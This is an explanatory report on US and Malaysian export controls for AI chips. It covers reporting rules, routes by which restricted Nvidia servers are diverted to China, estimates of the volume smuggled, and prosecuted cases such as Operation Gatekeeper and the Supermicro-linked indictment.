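# Declaring AI chip shipments: reporting rules, end-use checks and the detection of diversion

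## How do AI chips reach their buyers, and how are they diverted?

AI chips are processors that perform the many multiplications needed to train and run modern AI systems. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips in dispute, and data centres usually buy them already installed in servers. In October 2022 the United States began requiring government permission to send the most powerful chips to China. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the controls through its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS is the US Commerce Department agency that controls exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

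Restricted chips still reach China. Some go through a company that lied about who would use them, and others are transferred months after a legitimate delivery. Diversion is the movement of a controlled item to a user, place or use other than the one declared or permitted. Governments often lose track of the chips after the first sale. One possible remedy is the per-transaction declaration, a report to a government on a single shipment, sale or transfer, due before the goods move or soon after. Requiring these declarations might expose diversion that licences, inspections and remote location checks miss. Whether it would depends first on who already holds a record of each step and where in the chain the chips are diverted.

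### From the designer to the data centre

A data centre in Malaysia might order a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Nvidia designs the chips and orders them from a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC in Taiwan makes and packages most Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. The foundry keeps the order, the design files and a production history for each batch of silicon wafers. Packaging means cutting the wafer into chips, joining each chip to its memory and sealing the result. The packager can usually link a finished unit to the wafer it came from. The chips may then be shipped several times for testing before they reach a customer, so customs offices also hold records of shipments that are not sales.

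A server maker such as Supermicro or Dell builds the chips into a server. It gives the server a serial number and can list the serial numbers of the eight chips inside, which matters because almost everyone further down the chain handles crates, not individual chips. If a distributor buys the server and resells it, the two sales produce separate invoices and purchase orders, and each firm sees only its own. Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how and where they use them and to take part in in-person inspections, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*.

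The freight forwarder, the company that arranges transport, has the air waybill and the packing list, which list the sender, the recipient, and the number and weight of the crates. Customs has an export entry in the country of departure and an import entry in the country of arrival, each with a goods code, a value and the names of the parties. The data centre has a delivery receipt and an inventory, and its engineers can read the chips' serial numbers through software once the server is running.

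No single party holds all of this information. The manufacturer keeps the list of serial numbers, which customs entries normally omit. A server flown from Taiwan to Kuala Lumpur never passes through an American port, so the US government has no export entry for it. Invoices don't establish where the goods went either. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* put sales to Singapore, a city with few end users, at nearly 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, but servers billed to a Singapore company may be shipped elsewhere.

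### The terms of export control

In US law, an export is a shipment out of the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a re-export as a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. The server's trip from Taiwan to Malaysia is therefore a re-export wherever US rules cover it, even though nobody has used the server yet. The bureau's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines an in-country transfer as a change of end use or end user within a single foreign country, so a transfer can happen without the server being moved.

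The ultimate consignee is the party abroad that the exporter declares as the final recipient, and it cannot be a freight forwarder. It is not necessarily the company that uses the chips, because an operator can take delivery of a thousand servers and rent them all to somebody else.

A licence is a government's permission for a particular transaction, and it can carry conditions that last beyond delivery. For example, BIS revised its policy on licences for certain chips bound for China in January 2026 and, according to the Federal Register text, required the ultimate consignee to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. "Covered chips" means the AI chips that US rules control under classification number 3A090, the servers and computers containing them that are controlled under 4A090, and items under some related entries.

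What brings a chip under 3A090 is chiefly its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip multiplies. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its score there is the same. The formula includes bit length because a chip would otherwise look twice as powerful whenever its maker quoted the speed at the lower precision. (The regulation counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one step and then doubles the total, which gives the same score.) The October 2023 rule set the main threshold at 4,800, less than a third of the H100's score.

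The TPP of a server is the sum of its chips' TPP, which comes to roughly 127,000 for an eight-chip server. Applicants for a licence must state the total for each item they want to export, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. Officials can therefore use TPP to compare a shipment of older chips with a shipment of newer ones, though they can't use it to identify a particular chip.

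### Five routes of diversion

1. A false buyer at the first sale. A front company orders servers and names itself, or some other respectable firm, as the end user. Singapore's police have charged four people and four companies over alleged false claims of this kind to suppliers including Dell and Supermicro, as Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* reports. The sale and the shipment are real, so the seller could declare both, but an honest seller would simply pass on the buyer's lie. The exporter's record and the importer's record of the first journey would agree with each other. The lie comes out only when the front company can't produce the servers, or when an onward shipment turns up in someone else's records.

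2. Resale or re-export after a real delivery. The servers arrive where the papers said they would, and the holder later sells them or ships them on. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that works from public records, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Each onward sale is a transaction that a government could require the holder to declare. Here a new duty would add most, because the first seller's paperwork stops at delivery. A smuggler has every reason not to file, of course, so the evidence would usually be a gap: an import entry in one country with no declaration behind it in another. The last buyer is unlikely to help, since GZERO Media notes that vendors inside China face no local ban on selling the chips.

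3. Goods misdescribed or not declared at a border. In October Malaysian customs seized 30 servers worth about $12.1 million at Kuala Lumpur airport; the shipper had allegedly declared them as electronic components, according to Outlook India. Cruder signs turn up in trade data. Some of the high-value entries that C4ADS examined lacked a weight or a freight cost and gave suspiciously round import values, Tom's Hardware reports. Customs law already obliges someone to describe the goods at the crossing, so a further declaration helps only if officials compare it with the customs entry, or if the server maker has independently reported the same machine.

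4. Chips made by a foundry for a disguised designer. Nvidia has no part in this one. A restricted company designs its own chip and orders it through another firm, as Huawei did when it got round what SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-a-Mole* calls TSMC's weak checks on end customers. BIS answered with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule for foundries and packagers. It presumes that an advanced logic chip is a controlled one, and a Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) amendment describes three ways out, which depend on an approved designer, an approved packager or an authorised designer. The November 2026 rule adds a worldwide licence requirement where the designer is neither approved nor authorised, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A foundry could declare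 each order with the number of chips and the designer's name. But the foundry and its customer would give the same name, and to see through it an official would have to look at the chip design itself or at who owns the customer.

5. Remote use by a restricted company without any movement of the chip. Chinese engineers carried hard drives full of training data to Malaysia and rented servers there with advanced Nvidia chips, according to a summary of press reports in OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025). The company's Singapore subsidiary had signed an earlier lease, and the Malaysian operator later asked its client to register locally and so attract less scrutiny, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* describes. Nobody ships or sells a chip, so a declaration of chip transactions has nothing to record. A government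 would need reports on computing contracts instead.

The legal status of remote use has also changed more than that of any other route. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that earlier US rules restricted shipments but left rented capacity abroad largely open. Much of this use was therefore not diversion. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for covered chips bound for a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China access to more than 12 million in aggregate TPP, or about 760 H100s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

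Actual schemes mix the routes. One US indictment alleges the use of false end-user documents (route 1), shipment through Malaysia and Singapore, and then re-export to Chinese buyers (route 2). The first four routes each involve at least one physical shipment or sale that a duty to declare could cover, while remote use involves none.

### How many chips go astray

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, gives the most detailed estimate of the computing power smuggled into China through the end of 2025. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of all the computing power in China and 3 per cent of the world's. An H100-equivalent is the 8-bit speed of one H100, so a newer, faster chip counts as more than one. The median estimate for the number of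 chips is 466,000.

Epoch estimated the figure in two ways. The export-side estimate started with the diversion alleged in indictments and press investigations, about 157,000 chips (282,000 H100-equivalents). Epoch lowered this total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected schemes, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the China-side estimate, it multiplied the number of grey-market vendors (38 to 150 for 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (204 to 12,000). It used a higher upper limit on sales for the months in 2025 when the US restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China. Adding an allowance for buyers who bypass the vendors brought this estimate to about 700,000. The published estimate combines the two, with more weight on the export-side estimate.

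The weakest number in the calculation is the share of diversion that is detected. Epoch uses a median of 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent in its main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note. It draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud because nobody has measured the rate for chips. If the known schemes brought in 200,000 H100-equivalents, the true total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 2 million at 10 per cent.

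Two companies, Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud provider Megaspeed, also dominate the list of cases, accounting for about nine-tenths of it. Prosecutors allege that Supermicro employees diverted $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, but the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of them in China. The Megaspeed entry is the difference between the 136,000 or more chips that the company imported, according to press reports, and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia catalogued at Megaspeed's sites. The comparison does not show where the other 50,000 or so chips went, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

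Other estimates are similar, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they are not independent. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in CNAS (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips entered China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk started from that figure and reached 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch modelled its count of the Chinese grey market largely on the CNAS estimate. All three also rely on much the same newspaper investigations.

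Some claims are far higher. The Information, a technology news site, alleged that a single network moved around 240,000 Nvidia chips into China, according to Outlook India. Reuters could not verify the allegation. That would be more chips than in all the known cases on Epoch's list combined. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has ended up in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*. SemiAnalysis did not give a chip count, so Tom's Hardware divided the power by each chip's rated draw, which gives 1.5 million of Nvidia's newer B200s or 2.1 million of the older H200s. The count would be lower if the power figure includes the rest of the server and the cooling.

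By contrast, the 50 shipments that C4ADS traced were worth a total of $13.4 million, and its search of Chinese procurement records over about six months found 56 chips. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly, and it considers its totals almost certainly too low. The gap between its figures and the billions of dollars in the indictments suggests how rarely public records identify the chips.

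All these counts cover only hardware inside China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also includes chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely, and estimates the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million). Most of that comes from domestic suppliers and the cloud. Smuggling therefore accounts for only part of what China gains from restricted chips, perhaps the smaller part.

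Customs records provide another estimate, which doesn't depend on a guess about detection rates. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to a September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At roughly $31,000 per chip, a price implied by Epoch's numbers for Supermicro, the $3.2 billion gap would pay for about 100,000 chips. This conversion is rough, and customs gaps can have innocent causes, such as two countries filing the same goods under different codes or crediting them to different trading partners. Totals by country and year can't separate those causes from smuggling.

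## What must be declared about AI chip shipments today?

A company that ships a server out of the United States must first file a report called Electronic Export Information. The company or its freight forwarder enters it in the Automated Export System, a database that the Census Bureau runs with US customs. The filing is due two hours before a cargo flight's scheduled departure, or 24 hours before the goods are loaded onto a ship. It is generally required when the goods under one customs code are worth more than $2,500, and at any value if they need a licence. An eight-chip AI server costs around $250,000, so it always exceeds the minimum.

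The exporter must declare its own name, the ultimate consignee, any intermediate consignee and the country of final destination. It must also declare the quantity, the value, the customs code, the export-control classification and either a licence number or the reason it needs no licence. The declaration has no field for a server's serial number, although it has one for a used car's identification number.

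The government already uses these filings for more than trade statistics. The Bureau of Industry and Security takes its figures for international reports on conventional arms from them, so exporters don't have to report the same arms twice, according to *Part 743*, the export regulations on special reports. But the filing covers only goods that leave US territory, so it misses the many AI servers that never enter the country.

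### From Taiwan to Malaysia without a US filing

A server assembled in Taiwan and flown to Malaysia can still fall under US export law. The foreign direct product rule applies US controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. A foreign-made 3A090 chip covered by the rule remains subject to US law after a manufacturer installs it in a foreign-made board or server (National Law Review, 2026). The seller may therefore need a US license for the shipment, but it declares the export to Taiwanese customs and files nothing in the US Automated Export System.

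BIS would still learn of the shipment if the seller had to apply for a licence. Until November 2026, the seller usually didn't have to. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to ship covered chips almost anywhere, but BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule. A sale to a Malaysian-owned data centre could then go ahead with no US licence application or export filing.

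### The older special reports

Part 743 contains several reports that exporters file in addition to the ordinary export entry. Four of them show how differently the same agency has defined a report:

| Section | Goods | When due | Names the buyer? | Serial numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 743.1 | Sensitive dual-use goods exported without an individual licence | Twice a year | No, only the country | No |
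| 743.2 | High-performance computers for certain countries, including China | End of the month after export | Yes | Yes |
| 743.3 | Large unlicensed exports of thermal cameras to certain countries | Twice a year | Yes | Yes, where the camera has one |
| 743.9 | Advanced chips that a foundry makes for "authorised" designers | Four times a year | Only the designer | No |

The computer report in section 743.2 comes closest to a declaration for AI servers. The exporter must give the end user's name, address and contact person, the carrier, the air waybill number, and the model and serial number of each machine. It must also certify that the information is accurate to the best of its knowledge. An official could use the waybill number to find the cargo record and the serial numbers to check the machines in the buyer's building. The requirement dates from at least 2006 and was still in the eCFR,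 the government's online text of federal regulations, in July 2026, so a demand for serial numbers would not be new to computer exporters.

Reports under Section 743.2 can miss AI chips for two reasons. The section selects computers by "adjusted peak performance", which measures calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more. Scientific simulations need that precision, but AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer, so a chip designed for AI can get a low score. The reporting duty also covers only exports from the United States, which leaves out the flight from Taiwan to Malaysia.

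BIS added the foundry report in its January 2025 rule on due diligence, to cover chips made for less established designers. The foundry reports the designer's name and address, the product names and the quantity sold in the quarter, and attaches a form with the results of its customer checks. Each report is due 30 days after the quarter ends. A chip sold on 1 November may not appear in a report until 2 March. By then, the buyer could have installed it in a server and resold it.

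Foundries also do not have to report sales to designers that BIS has both approved and authorised. Nvidia is on the approved list, so the only special report that starts at the factory does not cover its chips, which make up most of the known smuggling. The foundry report is better suited to cases where a restricted company orders its own chips through a front, though the foundry can name only the customer it believes it has.

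### Notice before shipment to China

One US rule, the Notified Advanced Computing exception, does require exporters to notify BIS before shipping. It lets companies send China certain chips not intended for data centres without a full licence application. The exporter files a notice in BIS's online system and waits 25 days, after which BIS confirms that the exporter can use the exception and issues a licence number, according to Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024). The exporter must also have a written purchase order.

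The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) amendment of April 2024 applies this exception to re-exports as well as exports. A shipment from Taiwan to China under the exception therefore requires notice to BIS, even though it requires no US export filing. The same amendment moved transfers within China to a separate exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, which needs no notice, so BIS could know the first Chinese buyer in advance but never learn that the chips were transferred to a second.

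The notice requirement probably survived the November 2026 rule. Holland & Knight and National Law Review both list what the rule abolished, which was an exception for AI exports to favoured countries, another for small amounts of computing power, and a programme for approved data centres. Neither list includes Notified Advanced Computing. But exporters can't use it to supply a data centre covered by the new remote-access control, because that control allows no licence exceptions unless BIS provides otherwise.

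Data-centre chips for China need an individual licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, made some of them eligible for approval case by case and set out what the applicant must certify. One condition is that total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. A maker that had shipped 400,000 units to American users could therefore send up to 200,000 to China and Macau. According to the bureau's advance copy, the applicant must also certify that the Chinese orders will not take foundry capacity away from chips for American users.

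These certifications give BIS a running total and a promise about production, but not a record of each delivery. Another condition comes closer to providing one, because it requires an independent laboratory to test what the chips can do before each shipment leaves the United States. Chips made in Taiwan would therefore have to pass through American territory on their way to China, and the exporter would have to file Electronic Export Information for them. In principle, the US government may have a better record of legal shipments to China than it had of a delivery from Taiwan to Malaysia.

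A licence application describes one planned sale. For AI chips, the applicant must attach a purchase order or an equivalent contract, and BIS generally limits the licence to the quantity in that order, according to CustomsMobile. This prevents a company from getting permission for 5,000 servers with an order for 500. The application doesn't show how many servers the company later ships, or who has them a year after delivery.

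### Monthly reports under the November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed part of the gap between Taiwan and Malaysia. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence to send covered chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whichever country the chips come from. They also need one to transfer the chips within any of the five. BIS chose these countries because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others. According to A&O Shearman, goods already in transit on the publication date have 30 days, until 19 December, to arrive under the old terms.

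BIS decides these applications case by case, based partly on the destination's own export controls and how well its officials work with BIS on enforcement. This gives the five governments a reason to keep better records. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and tighter controls on the chips they can buy.

American companies have an exemption. The licence requirement does not apply where the ultimate consignee or end user has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in the United States. The condition is a monthly report under a new section, 743.10. For each transaction, National Law Review lists these required fields:

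- the parties and their ultimate parents;
- the ultimate destination;
- any additional end users;
- the export-control classification, down to the paragraph;
- the product name and its SKU, the seller's code for a particular model;
- the TPP;
- the quantity;
- the date of the transaction.

This is the closest current US law comes to requiring a declaration for each AI chip transaction. It covers re-exports and transfers as well as exports, so the server from Taiwan does get reported to the US government if an American company is to receive it. The field for the ultimate parent is also useful, because a subsidiary's name and address in Kuala Lumpur may not show who controls it. An official can compare the declared parent with company registers.

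The report is due by the first business day of the month after shipment, so the report for December 2026 is due by 4 January 2027. BIS would learn of a delivery on 31 December within days, but would not learn of one on 1 December for almost five weeks. Servers can leave a warehouse much sooner than that, so the report could help investigators reconstruct a diversion but would rarely let them stop one at the airport.

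The fields do not include a serial number. An SKU identifies a model, so every machine of that model has the same one. An American-owned company could report the delivery of 500 identical servers to Johor, sell 200 of them, and borrow 200 of the same model before an inspection. The number and model would still match the report. Serial numbers, which the server maker already has, would expose the substitution.

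The list also has no field for confirming that a shipment arrived. The reported date is the transaction date, which may be well before the data centre receives the servers. An exporter that honestly reports a shipment has met its reporting obligation even if a thief or a dishonest forwarder takes the servers on the way.

The form has no field for later resales, but a resale within Malaysia is an in-country transfer and so falls under the same rule. The seller needs a licence if the buyer is Malaysian. If the buyer is another American-owned company, the seller can use the exemption and must include the sale in a new monthly report. These applications and reports would record each new holder if every seller complied, but a company that sells its servers to a smuggler will neither apply for a licence nor report the sale, and the previous report will still show the company as the owner.

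Law firms disagree about who must file. A&O Shearman assigns the duty to the exporter, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) assigns it to the exporter, re-exporter or transferor. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) assigns it to the American recipient, in a one-line summary. The first reading is more likely, because two firms support it and the report's fields follow the seller's side of a sale. Either way, BIS gets one report per transaction. Matching, which means comparing two independent records of the same transaction, would require a second report from the other side or the importing country's customs entry.

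The exemption also means that the monthly reports cover the recipients BIS worries about least. To sell to a newly formed Malaysian trading company, the kind of buyer that appears in smuggling cases, the seller must apply for a licence. BIS then examines the sale in advance, which is a stronger control than a report five weeks later, although a sham buyer can still supply a false purchase order.

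Outside the five countries, many shipments still don't have to be declared. The rule keeps a general licence requirement for countries of security concern and, with exceptions for approved companies, for the United Arab Emirates. But a server shipped from Taiwan to a Japanese company in Japan normally needs neither a licence nor a monthly report. Smugglers who have used Malaysia could try a country on neither list, and BIS would have no declarations showing the change.

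Some of these requirements may still change, as BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. The filing instructions may also change, according to BIS's web page *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, which links to them.

### What 12 million TPP means

The rule's other main control is the licence requirement for data centres that rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. BIS (2026) says this is meant to stop companies from getting round the limits on physical shipments by renting computers in third countries. The requirement also counts customers from other countries under a US arms embargo, and it applies only if the supplier knows about the rental.

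Dividing the limit by the H100's TPP of about 15,800 gives

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

or 95 servers with eight chips each. Nvidia's newer B200 performs about 2,250 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 36,000, and around 333 of those reach the same limit. The calculation adds up raw capacity and takes no account of time. A Chinese company with 750 H100s is below the threshold whether it rents them for a week or for three years.

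The total covers "linked" data centres as well as single sites, so an operator can't avoid the limit by putting 400 H100s in each of two buildings and running them as one system. Both software and physical links count. Rentals from several unconnected operators are harder to add up, because each operator might supply 500 H100s without knowing about the others, and no government receives a list of the leases.

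Information about customers mostly stays with the companies. An exporter must obtain evidence of the data centre's customer checks, including whether Chinese companies own or control any of its clients, and be able to produce it. BIS can ask for this evidence during an investigation. It receives monthly reports of sales to American companies under section 743.10, but not a monthly list of the data centre's customers.

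Two situations do require a filing. Data centres that already sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a licence to continue, within 90 days of the effective date (by 17 February 2027). Suppliers can also use an exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products or posts for users, but only after they send BIS a report. The exemption does not cover systems that generate text, images or software, such as chatbots. The same computer can run either kind of program, so officials would have to examine the computing work itself to verify a supplier's claim.

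### Malaysia's duty to give notice

A US monthly report would be easier to check if Malaysia kept an independent record of the same servers. Washington asked for something similar in 2025. Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, told the Financial Times that the United States wanted his country to monitor every shipment involving Nvidia chips and make sure that servers reached the right data centres, according to Export Compliance Daily's summary of the interview, *US Reportedly Pushing Malaysia to Watch for Illegal Exports of US Chips* (2025).

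On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry issued a directive on advanced AI chips. Wong's Wall Street Journal article *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips* described it, citing the ministry, as a permit requirement for all high-performance US-origin chips "entering or leaving" the country. Such a requirement would come close to what Washington had asked for.

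The legal duty is narrower, since a company must give 30 days' notice only if it knows, or has reason to suspect, that the chips are for a restricted use. The directive rests on Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act, which has a general clause of this sort for goods that are not on the national control list, so the directive's text, MITI (2025), calls the chips "unlisted items". A later MITI notice on a workshop for freight companies describes the controlled activities as export, re-export and transhipment, and does not mention imports. A data centre that buys servers and intends to keep them therefore appears to have nothing to notify.

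A duty to declare all shipments makes violations easier to detect, because a server that turns up at the airport without a notice is evidence of an offence. If exporters must declare only shipments they find suspicious, a missing notice could mean that the exporter broke the law or that it saw nothing wrong, and officials must prove what it knew. They also can't use the notices to count chips, because the notices leave out ordinary shipments.

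Thirty days would still give officials far more time than the two hours before an American cargo flight. The directive also makes forwarders legally responsible for compliance, according to the workshop notice, and includes penalties for false declarations. A front company may disappear while its forwarder stays in business. Forwarders therefore have a reason to question a customer whose papers look wrong, though one that asks no questions might hope to claim that it suspected nothing.

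The directive's item codes closely follow the American ones. Malaysia uses 3U090 and 4U090 where the United States uses 3A090 and 4A090, and its codes for related computers end in "u" where the American ones end in "z". If both governments recorded these codes for every shipment, officials could compare their figures without first working out which goods were AI chips. However, Malaysia has no general requirement to declare the codes.

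In November 2026 the Malaysian government was planning a disclosure law that would collect data on power use. These data would not reveal the number of chips. A B200 draws about 1 kilowatt and an H200 about 0.7, so 10 megawatts could supply 10,000 B200s or about 14,000 H200s, before allowing for cooling and the rest of the server. The data would not reveal small diversions either, because the 760 H100s at the American remote-access threshold draw about half a megawatt, which is 0.5 per cent of the demand of a 100-megawatt data centre.

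Power data could be more useful if officials could compare it with import records. A company that imported 10,000 B200s and has drawn only 2 megawatts for a year has either left most of them unused or moved them elsewhere. On 1 December the minister requested a list of importers. Officials could use it to identify whose electricity use to examine, but a list of names lacks the quantities and dates needed for this comparison. If Malaysia had required a declaration for every import, officials could have compiled the names, quantities and dates from their own files.

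### Why customs codes don't pick out AI chips

Customs offices in Malaysia and most other countries record each declared import, but AI chips are hard to find in those records. The offices classify goods under the Harmonized System, a list of product codes whose first six digits are the same almost everywhere. The codes show what type of product something is, such as a processor or a computer, but not how fast it works.

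A bare AI chip generally belongs under 8542.31, the code for processors and controllers, which also covers the chips used in cars and washing machines. An AI server usually goes under 8471.50, which also covers ordinary servers and desktop computers sold without a screen. A circuit board that carries AI chips may go under 8471.80, for other computer units, or under 8473.30, for computer parts. One data centre's order can therefore arrive under several codes, none of which is specific to AI.

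Two processors with the same customs code can have different export-control classifications because they fall on opposite sides of the TPP threshold. US export filings include both the code and the classification, so American officials can search them directly for 4A090 servers. An import entry in Malaysia normally has only the customs code, value, weight and description.

Officials can narrow the search with the other fields. An AI server costs a quarter of a million dollars, many times the price of a common office server, so a high value per unit or per kilogram is a useful clue. The description may also include the model name. But the shipper supplies both the value and the description, and the servers that Malaysian customs seized in October had allegedly been described as "electronic components". A country can create a separate code for AI servers by adding its own digits after the first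 six. Honest importers would then be easy to count, but a smuggler could keep using the code for ordinary computers until someone opened the crate or compared the entry with the manufacturer's records.

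## How have AI chips been smuggled, and what exposed it?

In May 2025 American agents found Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse, in boxes labelled "Adapter Group". A New York shipping company had been using the same description in export declarations since March. The US government therefore had records of this trade, though false ones, before its agents saw any of the goods.

Smugglers in other cases allegedly lied to a supplier or an inspector, or resold servers without having to declare anything. Most of the accounts below come from prosecutors. They are allegations, except for what a defendant has admitted in a guilty plea.

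### Operation Gatekeeper: false export filings

Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for them. Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, and Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York.

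*Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a BIS special agent's sworn statement in the case against Yuan, alleges that the network lied at two points. Buyers told suppliers that the chips were for customers in the United States, or in countries such as Taiwan and Thailand that needed no licence (route 1, a false buyer at the first sale). Workers then replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an apparently invented brand, and the export papers described the chips as ordinary parts (route 3, goods misdescribed at a border).

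In its filings, the New York company gave the destination as an air freight facility near Toronto's airport, claimed that the goods needed no licence, and left the export-control classification blank. It named a Colorado company as the seller, but that company's address was a shared office where nobody had heard of it. One set of shipping papers listed a Hong Kong logistics company as the final recipient of three pallets.

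An official reading these filings in March could have found reason to question them, because air freight facilities handle other people's cargo and the seller had no visible business. But exporters of simple computer parts also claim that they need no licence, and many may leave the classification blank. Agents did not search the export database for the shipping company until May, the same month they visited the warehouse.

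A logistics firm led agents to the warehouse. On 10 May its representative told them about 14 pallets there and 26 more on the way. The firm's Chinese client had given it the number, weight and size of the pallets but no description of the contents. The representative had watched the client's engineers test one shipment, seen the Nvidia markings and taken photographs. On 12 May an undercover agent saw workers changing the labels. BIS eventually detained about $30.3 million of equipment, including 91 boards with eight H200s each. The investigation was already under way when the firm provided its information, and Fox does not explain what started it.

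After agents approached an employee of Yuan's company, the employee exposed a second, much smaller shipment of 85 older A100 chips worth about $663,000. The packing slip named a German company as the recipient, but after agents visited the warehouse, the destination became Taiwan. The new shipping papers described the goods as "contactors controller" in one place and "PCIE modules" in another. Agents also matched the Colorado address on the packing slip to the one on the earlier filings for Canada, but only after the employee had told them which shipment to examine.

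Messages sent after the first detention show why the date of a declaration matters. According to Fox, the participants discussed which company to present to BIS as the buyer. According to one of their documents, a second Colorado company, which had claimed to own the detained goods, was a shell, and contracts and invoices were missing. Yuan allegedly pointed out that the dates on the existing papers would not fit the new story. If the seller had been required to declare the sale when it happened, a government would already have had a buyer's name and a date on file. The group could still have declared a false buyer from the start, but it would have had to keep naming the same one.

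### Supermicro: a buyer worth $2.5 billion

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Supermicro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. They allegedly arranged for a South-East Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged route from American assembly plants to Taiwan, then to Company-1, and then in unmarked boxes to China.

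The scheme combined a false buyer (route 1) with re-export after a real delivery (route 2). Prosecutors focus on documents given to the manufacturer, Supermicro, rather than to a government. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false records to convince Supermicro's staff that Company-1 would use the servers itself.

A declaration from Supermicro would have contained the same lie, but the quantities might have raised doubts. *Inside Job* (The Wire China, 2026) reports that Company-1 accounted for about 5% of Supermicro's revenue in those two years. At $250,000 for an eight-chip server, $2.5 billion buys about 10,000 servers, or 80,000 chips. If they were all H200s, the chips alone would draw about 56 megawatts, so Company-1 would have needed a very large data centre or several smaller ones.

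As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance team became suspicious, held back shipments and began audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted, arranged for a friendly auditor and helped produce false leases showing that Company-1 had room for the machines. A landlord's records could have contradicted those leases if anyone outside the scheme had asked for them.

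Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of the servers, or around 2,000 machines at the same price, went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, months before an audit that August. Even a monthly report like the one BIS introduced in November 2026 would not have been due for the May shipments until 2 June. The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas for the audit, then prepared some of them again for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025.

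In October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Supermicro is not a defendant, and its chief executive has argued that the three men deceived the company too.

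The announcement of the charges does not explain how the investigation began. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the replicas, but only in late 2025, long after most of the sales. Reuters had already reported in 2024 that banned Nvidia chips had reached China in servers made by Supermicro and others, according to Singh, Freifeld and Nellis (2026) in *US charges three tied to Super Micro Computer with helping smuggle billions*.

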